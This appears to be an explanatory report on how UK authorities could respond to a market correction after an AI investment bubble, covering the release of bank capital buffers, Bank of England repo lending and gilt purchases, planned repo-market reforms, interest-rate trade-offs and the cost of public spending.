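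Releasing the buffer would help banks keep lending during a crisis. For a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted British loans, the 2% buffer is £4 billion. If the bank loses £4 billion and the buffer stays in place, its capital falls into a range where rules automatically restrict dividends and bonuses. Its managers may cut lending to get out of that range. If the Committee sets the buffer rate to zero, the restrictions start at a lower level of capital, so the bank has less reason to cut lending. When the Committee cut the rate from 1% to zero in March 2020, it estimated that banks could lend up to £190 billion more to businesses.

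Banks may not use the capital that the Committee frees by cutting the buffer, because they will hold on to it if they expect the Committee to restore the buffer a year later. The Committee has therefore said that rebuilding the buffer might take several years, and the Prudential Regulation Authority intends to release another buffer, which applies to important domestic banks, in a crisis. Inflation and public debt do little to limit the authorities' ability to release these buffers. But this policy works only through banks, and it cannot make worried companies want to borrow.

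The government would like banks to hold less capital in normal times. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter sent to Bailey in October, asks for further proposals, especially where requirements on domestic lending overlap. In November the FPC agreed that some of these requirements could fall, but warned that cutting requirements "much further would risk financial instability", Financial News reports. Its benchmark for the banking system's main capital is now about 13% of risk-weighted assets, down from 14% before December 2025.

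### Lending and gilt purchases by the Bank

If investors are selling good bonds only because they need cash, the Bank can lend them the cash. It already lends £242 billion through its weekly operations, £147 billion for one week and £95 billion for six months, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026), which reports a speech by Matt Roberts-Sklar of the Bank. But these operations mostly supply banks, which may not pass the money on. When the Bank simulated a severe shock, investors wanted to borrow more through repo than dealers were willing or able to lend.

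The Bank has created a facility that can bypass dealers and lend directly to insurers, pension schemes and pension-linked funds when the gilt market is breaking down. It opened to applications in January 2025. A pension fund facing a demand for £500 million could borrow against its gilts instead of selling them in a falling market. Hedge funds cannot use the facility, although they are now the larger worry. The Bank could help them only indirectly, and promising to rescue them would encourage them to borrow more.

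Such loans are fairly compatible with the fight against inflation, because the borrower soon repays them with interest and the Bank can keep its policy rate where it is. They solve a shortage of cash but cannot help a fund that owes more than it owns.

If lending is not enough, the Bank can buy gilts. In the 2022 crisis it bought about £19 billion in just over two weeks, and it had sold them all by mid-January 2023. Inflation was around 10% at the time, so high inflation does not rule out emergency purchases. The Bank made clear that the purchases were temporary and kept raising its interest rate.

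Purchases of this kind work when forced selling has pushed prices well below what other investors would normally pay. They would work much less well if investors thought Britain was borrowing too much, because yields would rise again when the Bank stopped buying. If it kept buying, investors might conclude that it was financing the government and demand higher yields to make up for future inflation. In *Central banks, bond markets and fiscal credibility*, Thomas (2026) reports that senior central bankers have given a similar warning that emergency interventions can gain time, but lasting stability depends on governments.

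### Reform of the gilt repo market

The Bank would rather prevent forced sales than respond to them, so it is considering minimum haircuts on gilt repo that does not go through a clearing house, and greater use of clearing houses. A minimum haircut would stop funds from financing gilts entirely with borrowed money. If hedge funds' net borrowing were at March's level of £74 billion, a 2% haircut would tie up about £1.5 billion. That is a modest sum for the whole industry, but the haircut would limit the most leveraged funds. It would also give lenders some protection before a crisis, which might make them less likely to raise haircuts during one.

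A fund that owns one gilt and has bet against a similar one bears little risk, so charging a full haircut on each position would penalise it for hedging. A senior Bank official has promised to calculate any minimum haircut across a fund's whole portfolio, according to Pielichata (2026), in *We won’t copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK*. This is fairer, but it could weaken the reform if the hedges fail in a crisis.

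A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and guarantees it to both. A dealer that borrows £100 million from one fund and lends it to another takes little risk, but the loan counts in full towards its leverage ratio. If both trades go through the same clearing house, the dealer can cancel one against the other and has room for more business. The Bank estimates that more clearing could free up to £19 billion of dealers' capacity in normal times and £24 billion under stress. The £24 billion is about an eighth of dealers' current net lending to key non-bank firms, so it would help in a crisis but would not guarantee that everyone could borrow.

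Hedge funds object that the changes could increase stress in the market, as Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress* reports. They have a point, because if borrowing becomes more expensive, funds will probably hold fewer gilts. The government may then have to offer a higher yield to find other buyers, which is costly when it has so much debt to sell. Clearing houses also ask for more collateral when prices swing, so funds would still face sudden demands for cash.

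Looser leverage rules for banks might not be enough to support the gilt market. *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* (Alexander, 2026) reports an industry panel's view that the market needs other support as government debt rises. A correction in the next few months would also come too soon for repo reform to help, because the Bank does not expect to publish its preferred package until the first half of 2027.

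### Interest rate cuts

The Bank of England is raising interest rates. It kept its policy rate at 3.75% in September and increased it to 4% in November (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026). Some American policymakers suggested a half-point rise in December (Central Banking, *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble*, 2026). Central banks could cut rates by several percentage points, which is more than they could in early 2020, when the Bank's rate was 0.75%, but inflation may stop them.

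A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows the conflict:

change in policy rate = 1.5 × change in inflation + 0.5 × change in output relative to normal

In the AI correction that Bank staff modelled, British output falls by 2.2%. With inflation unchanged, the rule suggests cutting the rate by 1.1 percentage points. If a new rise in energy prices also adds one point to inflation, the rule suggests raising the rate by 0.4 points (1.5 − 1.1), despite the fall in output.

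No central bank follows this rule mechanically. Many would ignore a rise in energy prices that they expected to be brief, and the correction itself would reduce inflation somewhat. If expensive energy mainly cuts what people spend, inflation should fade and the Bank can lower its rate, but if it mainly cuts what companies can produce, a lower rate would add to inflation. Participants at a meeting with members of the Bank's rate-setting committee on 18 November disagreed about these effects, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Group Weighs Energy Shock and Financial Risks* (2026).

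### Public spending

A government can support an economy in ways that a central bank cannot, for example by paying part of people's wages or energy bills. Some of its support is automatic, because tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise in a recession, which leaves households with more to spend than they would otherwise have.

High yields make deliberate support much more expensive than it was in the pandemic. A package worth 2% of national income would cost Britain about £60 billion. At a yield of 5%, borrowing that sum would add £3 billion a year to the government's interest bill. In much of 2020, when ten-year gilts yielded about 0.3%, it would have added less than £200 million a year.

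Britain could afford another £3 billion a year. The greater danger is that new borrowing would raise the yield on the other debt the government has to refinance. If energy shortages were limiting production, extra spending would also add to inflation. The Bank of England might then keep interest rates higher, which would undo part of the support.

The risk is smaller if the help is temporary and goes to the households and companies that need it most. The government could also spend during the recession and promise to raise taxes afterwards. That would work only if bond investors believed the promise, and they would have less reason to believe it if slower growth had just made the existing debt harder to service.
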